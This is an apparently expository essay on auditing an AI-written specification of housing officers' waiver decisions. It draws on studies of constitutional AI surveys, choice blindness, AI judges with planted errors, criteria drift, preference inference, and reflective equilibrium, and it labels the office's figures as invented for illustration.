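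The choice of substitute determines how hard the test is. Almost any housing specification would beat a library's rules on late books, so the specification of a neighbouring office with similar applicants is a much better choice. A small gap wouldn't prove that the office's specification is wrong, since the two groups of officers may judge hardship alike. But it would mean the 88% is no evidence that the model learned anything from the 2,000 files that it couldn't have copied from the neighbouring office's specification.

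## Asking people whether they agree with the clauses

A clause can match the officers' verdicts on every test file for the wrong reason. Suppose clause 88 reads, "If a support worker wrote the covering letter, waive the deadline." Officers waived the deadline in 40 of the 41 files with such a letter, so the clause would do well in almost any test on past files. (This figure and all the office's figures below are invented.) But an officer who reads the clause will probably object that the letter was never the reason. Support workers write for people in serious trouble, and officers waive the deadline because of the trouble. If a local charity starts writing letters for every late applicant, the clause will give wrong verdicts, and reading it is the easiest way to foresee this.

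Officers can also consider cases that nobody sampled by reading the clauses. A rare clause may not apply to any of 300 random files, but an officer can read it in a minute and think of an applicant it would treat badly. For clause 57, she can ask what should happen if the online form failed at noon and the applicant didn't try again before midnight, even if this hasn't happened yet.

The office therefore has good reason to ask its officers to read all 120 clauses and endorse or reject each one, though it is less clear what an endorsement proves.

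### Preferring one document to another

Bell and colleagues ran two surveys on lists of principles for AI systems. They made one list of ten principles with Grounded Constitutional AI and the other with Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses people's choices without their reasons. The grounded list covered false information, harm and bias as well as style. The other was almost entirely about style, and some of its principles were near-duplicates, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic".

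In the first survey, 51 people read both lists in random order. They said which list they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for governing AI across the United States. They also rated each list on its moral grounding, its coherence, and whether a diverse community could accept it.

| | Favoured the grounded list | Favoured the other list | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
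| For governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

In the second survey, another 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each list, and the preference for the grounded list disappeared. On a five-point scale, personal agreement averaged 4.44 for principles from the grounded list and 4.57 for those from the other list. Ratings of moral grounding averaged 3.90 and 3.96, although people who saw the complete lists had favoured the grounded one by 43 to 2. The other list scored slightly higher on all nine questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for fairness.

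Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. One likely reason is that people can notice an omission only when they see the whole list. A principle that asks for detailed answers is unobjectionable, but ten like it and nothing about honesty make a poor constitution. One participant chose the grounded list because only it dealt with false or harmful information. Similarly, officers who approve 120 clauses one at a time could approve a specification that has no clause for people who fled violence, so they also need to read the whole document and write down what is missing.

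The researchers then trained two copies of a small language model, one on each list. Although readers had strongly preferred one list, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%), and on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping (42.3% and 42.7%). They differed more on 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers classified 11% of the answers from the model trained on the grounded list as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other. The benchmarks probably missed this difference because a model can answer exam questions equally well whether or not it avoids harm.

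Neither survey shows that a list accurately describes anyone's judgement. The principles came from other people's choices and statements, and the participants never decided any cases that the researchers could compare with the lists. A participant might like the grounded list because it describes how AI ought to behave, even if his own choices between chatbot answers fit the other list better. Participants could also prefer one list to the other when both are wrong. Bell and colleagues present their lists as candidates that the people concerned should still discuss and ratify.

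*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) came closer to testing whether people recognise a description of themselves. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot for about a month. A language model then answered questions as each person, as someone with the opposite values, and as a random persona. The participants rated the unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions they had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?", the answers written as them averaged 4.83 and those written as someone with the opposite values averaged 2.27.

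People could therefore tell a reasonably accurate description from its opposite. But the random persona averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale, so a mildly favourable rating means little unless the auditor knows how the same person rates a wrong description. Yun and colleagues also warn that a persuasive explanation may convince people that an AI system understands their values better than it does.

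### Defending a position one never took

People sometimes endorse a statement because they believe they have already agreed with it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg demonstrated this with a magician's trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

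The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of its first page. When people folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of some statements, such as one with "permitted" in place of "forbidden", while the ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what the person had originally answered.

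Participants missed just over half of the reversals, even though the researchers counted a reversal as noticed if someone said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued against their original view at least once. This failure to notice a switch in one's own choice is called choice blindness.

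Indifference doesn't explain all the missed reversals, though some participants may have answered without holding a view. The unnoticed reversals moved people's ratings by 4.4 points on average, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others. Politically active people noticed reversals on current issues more often than on general principles. Officers may likewise be better at spotting a fault in a clause about hospital dates than in clause 103, which ranks need above fairness to punctual households.

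A large replication supports the main result but gives some reason for caution. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted a related Swedish experiment on political opinions. In the online version, they reversed 4,848 answers, and participants left 55% of them uncorrected. But unlike the Swedish participants, the Argentine participants hardly changed their voting intentions. About 5% of those with reversed answers switched, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

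The Argentine participants were also less confident in the reversed answers than in their real ones, even when they did not correct them. The online reversals were mild, since anyone who had agreed with a statement, however strongly, saw a mark just on the disagreeing side of the middle. Some people may have noticed the change and not thought it worth correcting. An auditor should therefore ask officers how confident they are in each endorsement, since low confidence may point to a fault that the officer hasn't put into words.

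Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar switch on choices between chatbot answers, which many machine-written lists of principles are built from. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times for each person, that page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

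The 91% probably overstates the danger for a housing office. The participants had no personal stake in the answers and couldn't see the two side by side when they explained their choice. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so many of them may have had only a slight preference. An officer who has decided waivers for ten years knows her subject much better than the participants knew theirs.

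No study appears to have repeated these experiments with AI-written summaries of a person's own views, the closest parallel to a machine-written specification. If the office presents clause 103 to an officer as a summary of her practice, she may assume that she already agrees with it and supply the reasons herself. The office could test this by having a model summarise each officer's reasons from her old files, then reversing one point and asking her to correct the summary.

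Reading can also change a person's views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI-generated summary of a publicly debated issue reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than people who saw none. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had brief conversations with any of three commercial language models then put relatively more weight on independence and personal success, and less on tradition and concern for others. They also reused the model's words in advice they wrote themselves. The change in values was shorter-lived than the effect in the first study, and had receded by the next task. A clause may also influence the verdict an officer gives straight after reading it, so the office should collect her verdict before she reads the clause.

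### Spotting an error without changing a verdict

Experts who have already made their own judgement do notice many errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI judge could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

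The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. A planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct score about 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77). If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. The share of errors they caught rose with the size of the error, from 29% for errors of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four.

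These rates would be a problem for the housing office. Suppose ten of the 120 clauses are wrong and an officer judges them about as accurately as the average expert judged the scores. She would flag about four of the wrong clauses and 11 of the sound ones.

A second reader would help if the two tended to miss different faults. If each independently caught 44% of the faults, together they would catch 69%. But people with the same background often share blind spots. In one video on meiosis, the narration put DNA replication at the wrong stage. The AI judge flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Similarly, seven housing officers could all miss a clause that conflicts with a law none of them knows.

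The experts seldom revised their own scores, changing 17% where the AI score was correct and 21% where it was a planted error. Keeping one's own score is often the right response to a planted error, so the low rate isn't a failing in itself. But it means an auditor who looks only for changed verdicts will miss much of what readers noticed. If an officer rates her agreement with a clause at 2 out of 5 and then lets it stand, the auditor should treat the clause as disputed until someone has investigated it.

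Seeing the AI judge's unaltered scores may also have made the experts more accurate. Their average error on these items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI judge's comments, and the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when Dong and colleagues used references made from the experts' blind scores alone. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no group scored the videos twice without AI help. An office that takes blind verdicts first can still let officers reconsider after reading, as long as it records both answers.

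### Standards that change during the reading

An officer may reject a clause on Friday that she would have endorsed on Monday, because working through cases has changed her standards. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine people who had built software on language models use a tool for writing automatic checks. A language model had picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets, and the participants marked its outputs as good or bad.

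Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of failure they hadn't thought of, even though the tool made them start over to do it. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Participants therefore had to start grading outputs before they could discover the criteria they needed to grade them.

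Some of this drift can reasonably be called error. The two participants relaxed their rule in response to what the model produced, which resembles lowering the pass mark because the class did badly. If officers do the same with a specification, it will appear to match their judgement because their judgement has moved towards it. Sticking to earlier standards can also lead to errors. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades, without believing that the output was bad.

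Shankar and colleagues are more sympathetic to the view that drift is learning. They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme after seeing their students' common mistakes, then regrading the earlier work. They doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, and point out that courts also keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Some questions don't occur to people until they see a case that raises them. One participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when deciding whether the model could list "Nike" if the tweet contained only "#Nike".

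Both descriptions are probably right about some changes, and an auditor can often tell which applies by asking the officer to use her new standard on the earlier cases, as the teachers do. Suppose that after 40 files an officer begins to require proof of every hospital stay. If she would now refuse the earlier applicants who had no proof, she has probably changed her policy, but if she would still grant their waivers, she may just be tired or annoyed by the last few files. Another officer can also read the same files in reverse, since a real improvement shouldn't depend on their order. An auditor should be particularly suspicious of a change that makes the specification look better, because the specification itself may have caused the change.

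The study can't show how common either kind of change would be among housing officers. Its nine participants spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, most of them on a task the researchers supplied.

### A procedure for reading the clauses

The office can guard against many of these problems by controlling what officers see and when. It should tell them at the start that someone has altered some of the clauses, and why. This may make them read more carefully, which does no harm as long as they read the unaltered clauses with the same care.

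For each clause, the auditor prepares two short cases that the clause ought to decide, one typical and one difficult. For clause 14, the typical case could be a patient who applied ten days after leaving hospital, and the difficult case could be one who applied 41 days after leaving but only 26 days after her treatment ended. The officer decides a batch of cases and gives her reasons before she reads any clauses. She then rates her agreement with each clause and her confidence in that rating. If she changes a verdict after reading, the office keeps the first and records the second beside it.

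Some officers should receive a reversed version of a clause in place of the original. For clause 103, the reversed version would give the punctual household's place more weight than the late household's need. Suppose that a share *y* of officers would endorse either version, and that a share *t* of the others agree only with the original while the rest agree only with the reverse. The endorsement rates for the original (*A*) and the reverse (*R*) are then

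$$A=y+(1-y)t,\qquad R=y+(1-y)(1-t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=A+R-1.$$

If officers endorse 90% of the original clauses and 40% of the reversed ones, *y* is 30%. Among the officers whose answer depended on the content, *t* is 0.60 divided by 0.70, or about 86%. With only seven officers, the office should calculate this over a whole set of clauses, because the figures for a single clause would mostly reflect chance.

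The formula is correct only if nobody would reject both versions. But an officer might reasonably reject both if she thinks need and place in the queue deserve equal weight. In general, *A* + *R* − 1 is the share who would endorse both minus the share who would reject both, so it can understate how many officers are careless enough to endorse both. The auditor can reduce the problem by also offering "it depends" as an answer and counting it separately.

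Auditors can also reword a clause to test whether its phrasing affects officers' answers. Clause 103, for example, could become "Let a late household in greater need overtake a household that applied on time." If an officer endorses the original but rejects this version, the auditor should ask her about a particular pair of households before recording her view. Each officer should read the second version on another day, when she is less likely to remember her first answer.

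Before endorsing any clause, the officer also tries to write a counterexample, a case where the clause would give the wrong verdict. This keeps her from approving a clause as soon as she thinks of one deserving applicant. For clause 14, she might think of a man who went home after two days and then had treatment every day for six weeks, which would show that the 30 days run from the wrong date. If she can't think of a counterexample after a few minutes, she writes down the kinds of applicant she considered.

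An officer can usually invent some strange case that defeats a sensible clause, so a counterexample shouldn't automatically lead to rejection. Hall and colleagues mention earlier research in which asking people to consider the opposite view changed their attitudes, and an officer could similarly persuade herself to reject a sound clause. To guard against this, the auditor can give the counterexample to a second officer who hasn't read the clause. If the second officer's verdict also contradicts the clause, the clause probably needs an exception.

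### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted errors let the auditor estimate how many real faults the officers have missed. Suppose that someone who won't be reviewing the clauses plants ten errors, such as a wrong date or a missing exception. The officers catch seven of the ten, and they also find seven real faults. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, the officers found 70% of the real faults too. With *P* planted errors, *p* of them caught and *f* real faults found, the estimated total number of real faults is

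$$\hat F=f\times\frac{P}{p}=7\times\frac{10}{7}=10.$$

About three real faults therefore remain in the document. Some of the clauses that officers flag will be sound, so the auditor should count a flagged clause as a real fault only after checking it against the files or against other officers' blind verdicts.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. If officers catch seven of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, so the number of real faults left could be from about one to 13. With 40 planted errors and 28 caught, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 53% to 83%, and the range for the number left to about one to six. (These ranges leave out chance variation in how many real faults the officers found.) But with 40 errors in a document of 120 clauses, up to a third of what the officers read would be wrong on purpose, and they might start to reject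 clauses by habit.

The assumption that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones is harder to defend. A person who plants errors tends to choose clear ones, while a fault that has survived until the review may be subtle. Dong and colleagues found that experts caught four-point errors 55% of the time and two-point errors 29% of the time. If all the planted errors were as obvious as the four-point errors and the real faults were like the two-point errors, finding seven real faults would suggest a total of about 13, when the actual total would be nearer 24. The auditor can get a better estimate by planting errors of several sizes and reporting the catch rate for each.

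A planted error also has to be wrong in the officers' own judgement. If someone changes the 30 days in clause 14 to 45 and every officer endorses the clause, they may have missed the change, or they may prefer 45. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but analysed only 26, excluding cases where the experts' consensus was unclear or a reader would have needed knowledge from outside the video. The housing office should use only errors that clearly contradict the files or the officers' blind verdicts. Someone has to remove every planted error after the review, so the auditor needs a complete list from the start.

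The total number of faults can also be estimated without planting errors, by having two officers read separately. Suppose one finds seven real faults, the other finds six, and five of these are the same. The second officer found five of the first one's seven, so her catch rate is about 71%, and her six faults imply a total of about 8.4. The two officers found eight different faults between them, so almost none would remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the officers miss faults independently. If they share a blind spot, it will be too low.

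Neither method finds rules that the model left out, because officers are only asked about the clauses it wrote. To test whether officers notice omissions, the auditor can remove five well-supported clauses from the officers' copies and ask them to list what is missing. If they notice only one of the five, the fact that they report no other gaps is weak evidence that none exist.

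## Clauses that no record of decisions can settle

The housing officers grant fewer waivers late in the day. They waived the deadline on 64% of the files they opened before noon and on 47% of those they opened after four o'clock, although clerks handed out the files in no particular order. (These figures and all the office's figures below are invented.) The language model noticed the pattern and wrote a clause for it:

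- Clause 96. Once an officer has granted ten waivers in a day, grant another only if the hardship is grave.

The officers may have been tired, in which case the clause turns the effect of their fatigue into policy. But they may also have acted deliberately. Every waiver pushes punctual households down the list, so an officer who has already granted ten could reasonably be stricter with the eleventh.

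Better data can narrow this down. If tiredness is the cause, waivers should become rarer late in the day even when an officer has refused nearly everyone, whereas a limit would depend on how many waivers she has granted. If the auditor finds that the number of waivers matters and the hour doesn't, the officer may still be either keeping to a limit she believes in or following a habit she would disown. The files fit both, because people who have just been generous ten times may turn strict without believing that they should.

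Settled verdicts don't help here either. The office collects them from officers who decide at most eight files a day, so none of them can grant ten waivers in a day. The auditor would find no drop and might conclude that clause 96 is wrong. But the office chose that limit because it assumed that verdicts from the end of a long day shouldn't count, which is the point in dispute.

The sensible next step is to ask the officers, and if all seven disown clause 96, the auditor can delete it. The auditor would then be making a good assumption that didn't come from the files, namely that what officers say on reflection counts for more than what they repeatedly did.

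### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals

The difficulty doesn't depend on tired officers or missing data, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two components. A reward function *R* gives the value she places on each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. Her policy *π* is what she would do in every situation, and a pair of planner and reward function explains the policy if

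$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so collecting more files can't help.

The paper's first step is to show that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: some planner produces the policy *π* whatever the rewards are. Without some assumption about how competent the officers are, the 2,000 decisions are therefore compatible with any values the officers might hold. A system that acts on a wrong guess about those values could do great harm. By an earlier theorem that the paper uses, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

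Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. The second step is that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then construct three explanations that are about as short as any explanation could be:

| Kind of agent | What she values | How she acts |
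|---|---|---|
| Rational | Exactly what she does: 1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | The opposite: −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing: 0 for every action | Follows her policy regardless |

When an officer waives the deadline for a hospital patient, she may want to waive it, she may hate waiving it and always do what she hates, or she may want nothing and act from habit.

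All three explanations are short because each adds only a few lines of code to the policy. No complete explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy back. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol.

A similar trick produces an opposite for every explanation, including the right one. Define the planner −*p* as the one that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

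$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

If the officers are kind and make a few mistakes, their files can be explained equally well by supposing that they are cruel and fail at nearly everything they try. The two explanations are almost the same length, and nothing guarantees that the true one is shorter.

The third step is that the true explanation is longer than the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and admit that their case for it is mostly qualitative. An explanation that separates goals from mistakes has to give the size of every bias in every situation. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation has to include that difference. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, but cultures disagree about this, and some people change their minds about it when they hear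 an argument. Finally, many people have looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

This is the weakest step in the argument. If people do act by combining goals with limited abilities, the true explanation may be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. A similar argument would seem to rule out physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists worry that preferring simple laws would lead them to it.

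But the choice between two descriptions that fit the same records matters more to an auditor than to a physicist. Two physical theories that predict the same events are usually equally useful, whereas "they want to help patients" and "they want to harm patients and keep failing" predict the same files but call for opposite reforms. The result about opposites also holds even if the third step doesn't.

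In a talk on the paper, Armstrong gave a milder example of a simple explanation: people are fully rational, so every decision they make is the best possible one. A language model comes close to applying this explanation when it turns each pattern in the files into a clause, which is how the housing specification got clause 96.

Clause 96 may predict the recorded verdicts very well, and none of this matters to someone who only wants that. But if the specification has to leave out the officers' mistakes, or cover cases they never decided, someone has to say which parts of their behaviour were mistakes.

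### What shared assumptions can and can't settle

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree about what those goals are. For example, nobody at the housing office suspects the officers of hating hospital patients. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this point themselves and conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to infer the rest from data.

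This reply makes the theorem much less alarming. A single assumption, for example that officers mostly try to do what they think is right, rules out the anti-rational officer and many stranger ones. But the assumption doesn't come from the record, which is the main point, and the reply depends on it. If the auditor deletes clause 96 because "nobody thinks a household's chances should depend on its place in the day's pile", the deletion is based on that sentence, not on any of the 2,000 files. The auditor should write the sentence next to the clause, where an officer can object to it.

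Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and have probably absorbed many of these assumptions. A model asked about the drop in waivers would probably suggest tiredness unprompted. That explanation would often be right, but it would be an assumption from the training data that no officer had checked.

Shared assumptions also tend to be lacking where an auditor most needs them. Almost everyone agrees that tiredness is a poor reason to refuse a waiver, but far fewer agree on whether a late household in greater need should be placed ahead of a punctual one, as clause 103 requires.

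Knowing more about the officers' brains wouldn't remove the need for an assumption. In a comment on another of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes asked him whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that he would say no unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. That seems right. Even if a scan proved that an officer was exhausted at four o'clock, she might still have been right to be strict.

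### When the officers didn't know what was at stake

An officer can also give a misleading verdict because she has false beliefs about the case. This ambiguity is easier to remove, at least in theory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out the conditions under which knowing what a person believed about each case is enough to recover her values from her ratings.

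They assume that the person cares about a fixed list of features and gives each a weight $r_\omega$. If $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature *ω* is really present in case *ξ*, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly she believes it is present in a case *o* that she has seen, then

$$\text{true value of } \xi=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,r_\omega,\qquad \text{her rating of } o=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,r_\omega.$$

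The observer knows the ratings, the beliefs and the real features, and wants to infer the weights. The main theorem shows that the ambiguity vanishes if the real features of every possible case are a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater believed she saw.

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories based on their rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives −3 to a story with one unit each of rule-breaking and moral lessons, 1 to a story with one unit each of non-linearity and moral lessons, 0 to a story with one unit each of scariness and moral lessons, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linearity and two of moral lessons. The only weights that fit these ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linearity, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons, so the four ratings are enough to predict how she would rate any other story.

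In another example, people rate code but never notice a security hole. Their ratings then contain no information about how much they dislike security holes, so a system could infer that people like them. Adding one piece of code in which they do notice a hole fixes the problem, even if they still miss holes in the other code.

Clause 103 has the same fault as the code ratings. If the officers never saw which punctual households lost their places, the files fit equally well whether officers would care a great deal about those households or not at all. The office can fix this by showing officers some applications together with the household that a waiver would displace. It would need more than one such file, because Lang and Forré assume exact numerical ratings, while real officers only waive or refuse and sometimes make mistakes.

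The theorem doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, though, because Lang and Forré make an assumption about the person's planner. They assume that her ratings follow from her values once her beliefs are known. If "tenth waiver of the day" were on the list of features, their method would give it a weight and treat the officers' strictness as one of the officers' values.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that in practice nobody knows exactly what people believe about a case, or even which features they use. They prove that a broader model of the person's beliefs can be used in place of the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the broader model from a large AI model, for example by telling the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, but they call the proposal preliminary.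 For any ambiguity that remains, they propose studying ways to choose among the candidates, perhaps using prior knowledge of what human values look like, which would again be a normative assumption.

### Choosing a text that people find plausible

If normative assumptions have to come from people, one approach is to ask people directly how plausible they find the specification. Paul Christiano proposed a scheme in 2020 that does this, which he called learning the prior. It was designed for forecasts and similar questions, where there may be more data than anyone can study. The idea is to find a text *Z*, containing background facts and rules of thumb, that maximises

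$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,Z).$$

*D* is the set of observed cases, each with a question *x* and an answer *y*. Prior(*Z*) is how plausible a person finds the text before seeing the data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability she would give to the answer if she took the text as true. She never has to consider more than one case at a time. Machine-learning models imitate both kinds of judgement, so that a computer can compare a great many texts, and people then use the winning text to answer new questions. (If the text is too long for anyone to read, they will need AI assistance.)

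Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains why the first term is needed. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the bottom half" fit the labels equally well, but only the first also fits a husky on grass. People find the first far more plausible, so the scheme selects it. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and finding the best text could be very hard.

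With forecasts, the second term soon dominates. Suppose one text gives each actual outcome a probability of 60% and another gives it 50%. After 100 forecasts, the likelihood ratio is $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million to one, in favour of the first text. Even a person who had found the second text a thousand times more plausible would then have to prefer the first.

Suppose one text attributes the drop in waivers to tiredness and the other to a considered limit. If both assign the same probability to every recorded verdict, no number of files can favour one over the other. Someone who initially found one text a thousand times more plausible will still do so after 2,000 cases. For clause 96, the formula therefore returns people's initial views of the two readings.

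This suggests a general worry about claims about what ought to count. Later events show whether a forecast was right, whatever the forecaster believes. But when a late household overtakes a punctual one under clause 103, no later event shows whether it should have. The only further evidence is more human verdicts, so the specification depends much more on what people find plausible than a forecast does.

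### Whether verdicts can serve as data

The worry is partly mistaken, because verdicts on cases can contradict a principle that people find plausible. An officer may find clause 103 plausible and still side with the punctual household in 15 of 20 concrete pairs. If she judged the pairs blind, she wasn't trying to confirm or refute the clause, so her verdicts are evidence against it. A text that sounds noble but gives the wrong answers will score badly on the second term of Christiano's formula, just as a bad forecasting text does.

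Unlike the outcomes used to check a forecast, the verdicts come from the same people whose judgement of plausibility is in question. If the officers share a prejudice against applicants with unusual names, it may affect both their verdicts and their view of the clauses, and more verdicts will only confirm it. A forecaster's prejudice, by contrast, eventually makes her forecasts less accurate.

How serious this is depends on what the auditor wants to know. The officers' verdicts are evidence of whether clause 103 is just only as far as the officers are good judges of justice. But an audit tests whether the clause describes how these officers judge, and their verdicts are the right data for that, even when the verdicts are prejudiced. So in most cases the auditor can check the specification against outcomes, namely verdicts that nobody knew in advance.

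The same worry arises whenever the auditor must choose which verdicts count. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes turning a pool of raw and contradictory moral signals into considered judgements by filtering them for quality, consistency and bias. It counts the human ratings used to train language models among those judgements. Such filtering is sensible, but whoever does it must already know what counts as bias. If one auditor discarded the housing office's late-afternoon verdicts as tired and another kept them as considered, each would find that the remaining data supported their choice.

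### Tests for a clause without an outcome

Philosophers have a standard method for working out principles without an external check. As *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) describes it, people start with their existing moral convictions and take them seriously unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. They look for principles that would explain those convictions and consider independent arguments for the principles. When a conviction and a principle conflict, either may have to change. The process ends when nothing needs further adjustment, a state called reflective equilibrium.

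Suppose the officers accept clause 103 in general. The auditor then shows them a late household in slightly greater need than a retired man who has waited six years and can barely manage his stairs. They refuse the household a waiver, and instead of changing that verdict, they amend the clause so that need outranks place only when the late household is in a higher band of need. Under the amended clause, they would have to refuse a woman who fled violence if a punctual household were in the same band, so they add an exception. On another file, they find the clause more convincing than their first reaction and give up the reaction.

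Critics object that people who start from different convictions may reach different views, each of them coherent. Computer simulations support this objection. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a formal model of reflective equilibrium increased agreement but didn't lead to a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual was guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but a community still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. The two results are compatible because views can move closer together while remaining numerous.

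Freivogel replies that reflective equilibrium is best understood as a pluralist account of justification, which allows more than one result to be justified. An auditor can accept this more easily than a moral philosopher can, because the office needs to know only where its seven officers end up, and they start with similar training and experience. If they divide into two stable camps, the auditor learns that neither camp's clause describes the judgement of all seven. The simulations use artificial agents, so they can't predict how often officers will divide this way.

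Coherence also doesn't make a view good. In a 2025 workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines a narcissist whose preferences would survive any correction of his logic or facts, so an accurate specification of his judgement would describe narcissism. That is a reason to criticise the officers' policy separately, but it isn't a fault in a test of accuracy.

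Another test is whether officers keep their view when they hear arguments and when the order changes. Four officers could read the case for need before the case for the punctual household, while the other three read them in reverse. Some weeks later, the two groups would swap orders. Each officer would also decide a few pairs of households, in a different order each time. If most officers end with the same view both times, the order probably isn't producing their answers.

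Stubborn people's views are stable too, and a prejudice may be the most stable view an officer has. An officer who changes her mind after a good argument may have learned something. The test is therefore better at finding doubtful clauses than at confirming good ones. If four officers endorse clause 103 only when they read the case for need last, nobody should record it as the officers' judgement. If all seven endorse it in every order, the auditor can rule out an effect of reading order, but the clause could still be wrong for other reasons.

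The office could also have several writers produce specifications without seeing each other's work, each from a different random selection of the files. To check whether the specifications agree on the disputed point, the auditor should compare their verdicts on a set of test cases, since clauses that are worded differently can agree in substance. No published study appears to have tried this for disputed values.

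The main objection is that the writers may share assumptions. Language models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so the auditor may learn nothing new about the officers if three of them all attribute the drop in waivers to tiredness. Suppose a clause has two possible readings and each writer picks the wrong one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, two writers who agree are both wrong about 6% of the time (0.04 out of 0.68). If they always make the same errors, the second writer adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%.

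The auditor can reduce the overlap by including a person who knows housing but has never worked in this office, and by asking all the writers to list their assumptions. Where the specifications differ, the lists may show why. A disagreement is useful even between similar writers, because it proves that the files left room for a choice.

### When there may be nothing to discover

All these tests assume that the officers have a judgement about clause 103 that enough care would reveal. Chang's work on hard choices gives a reason to doubt this. She argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

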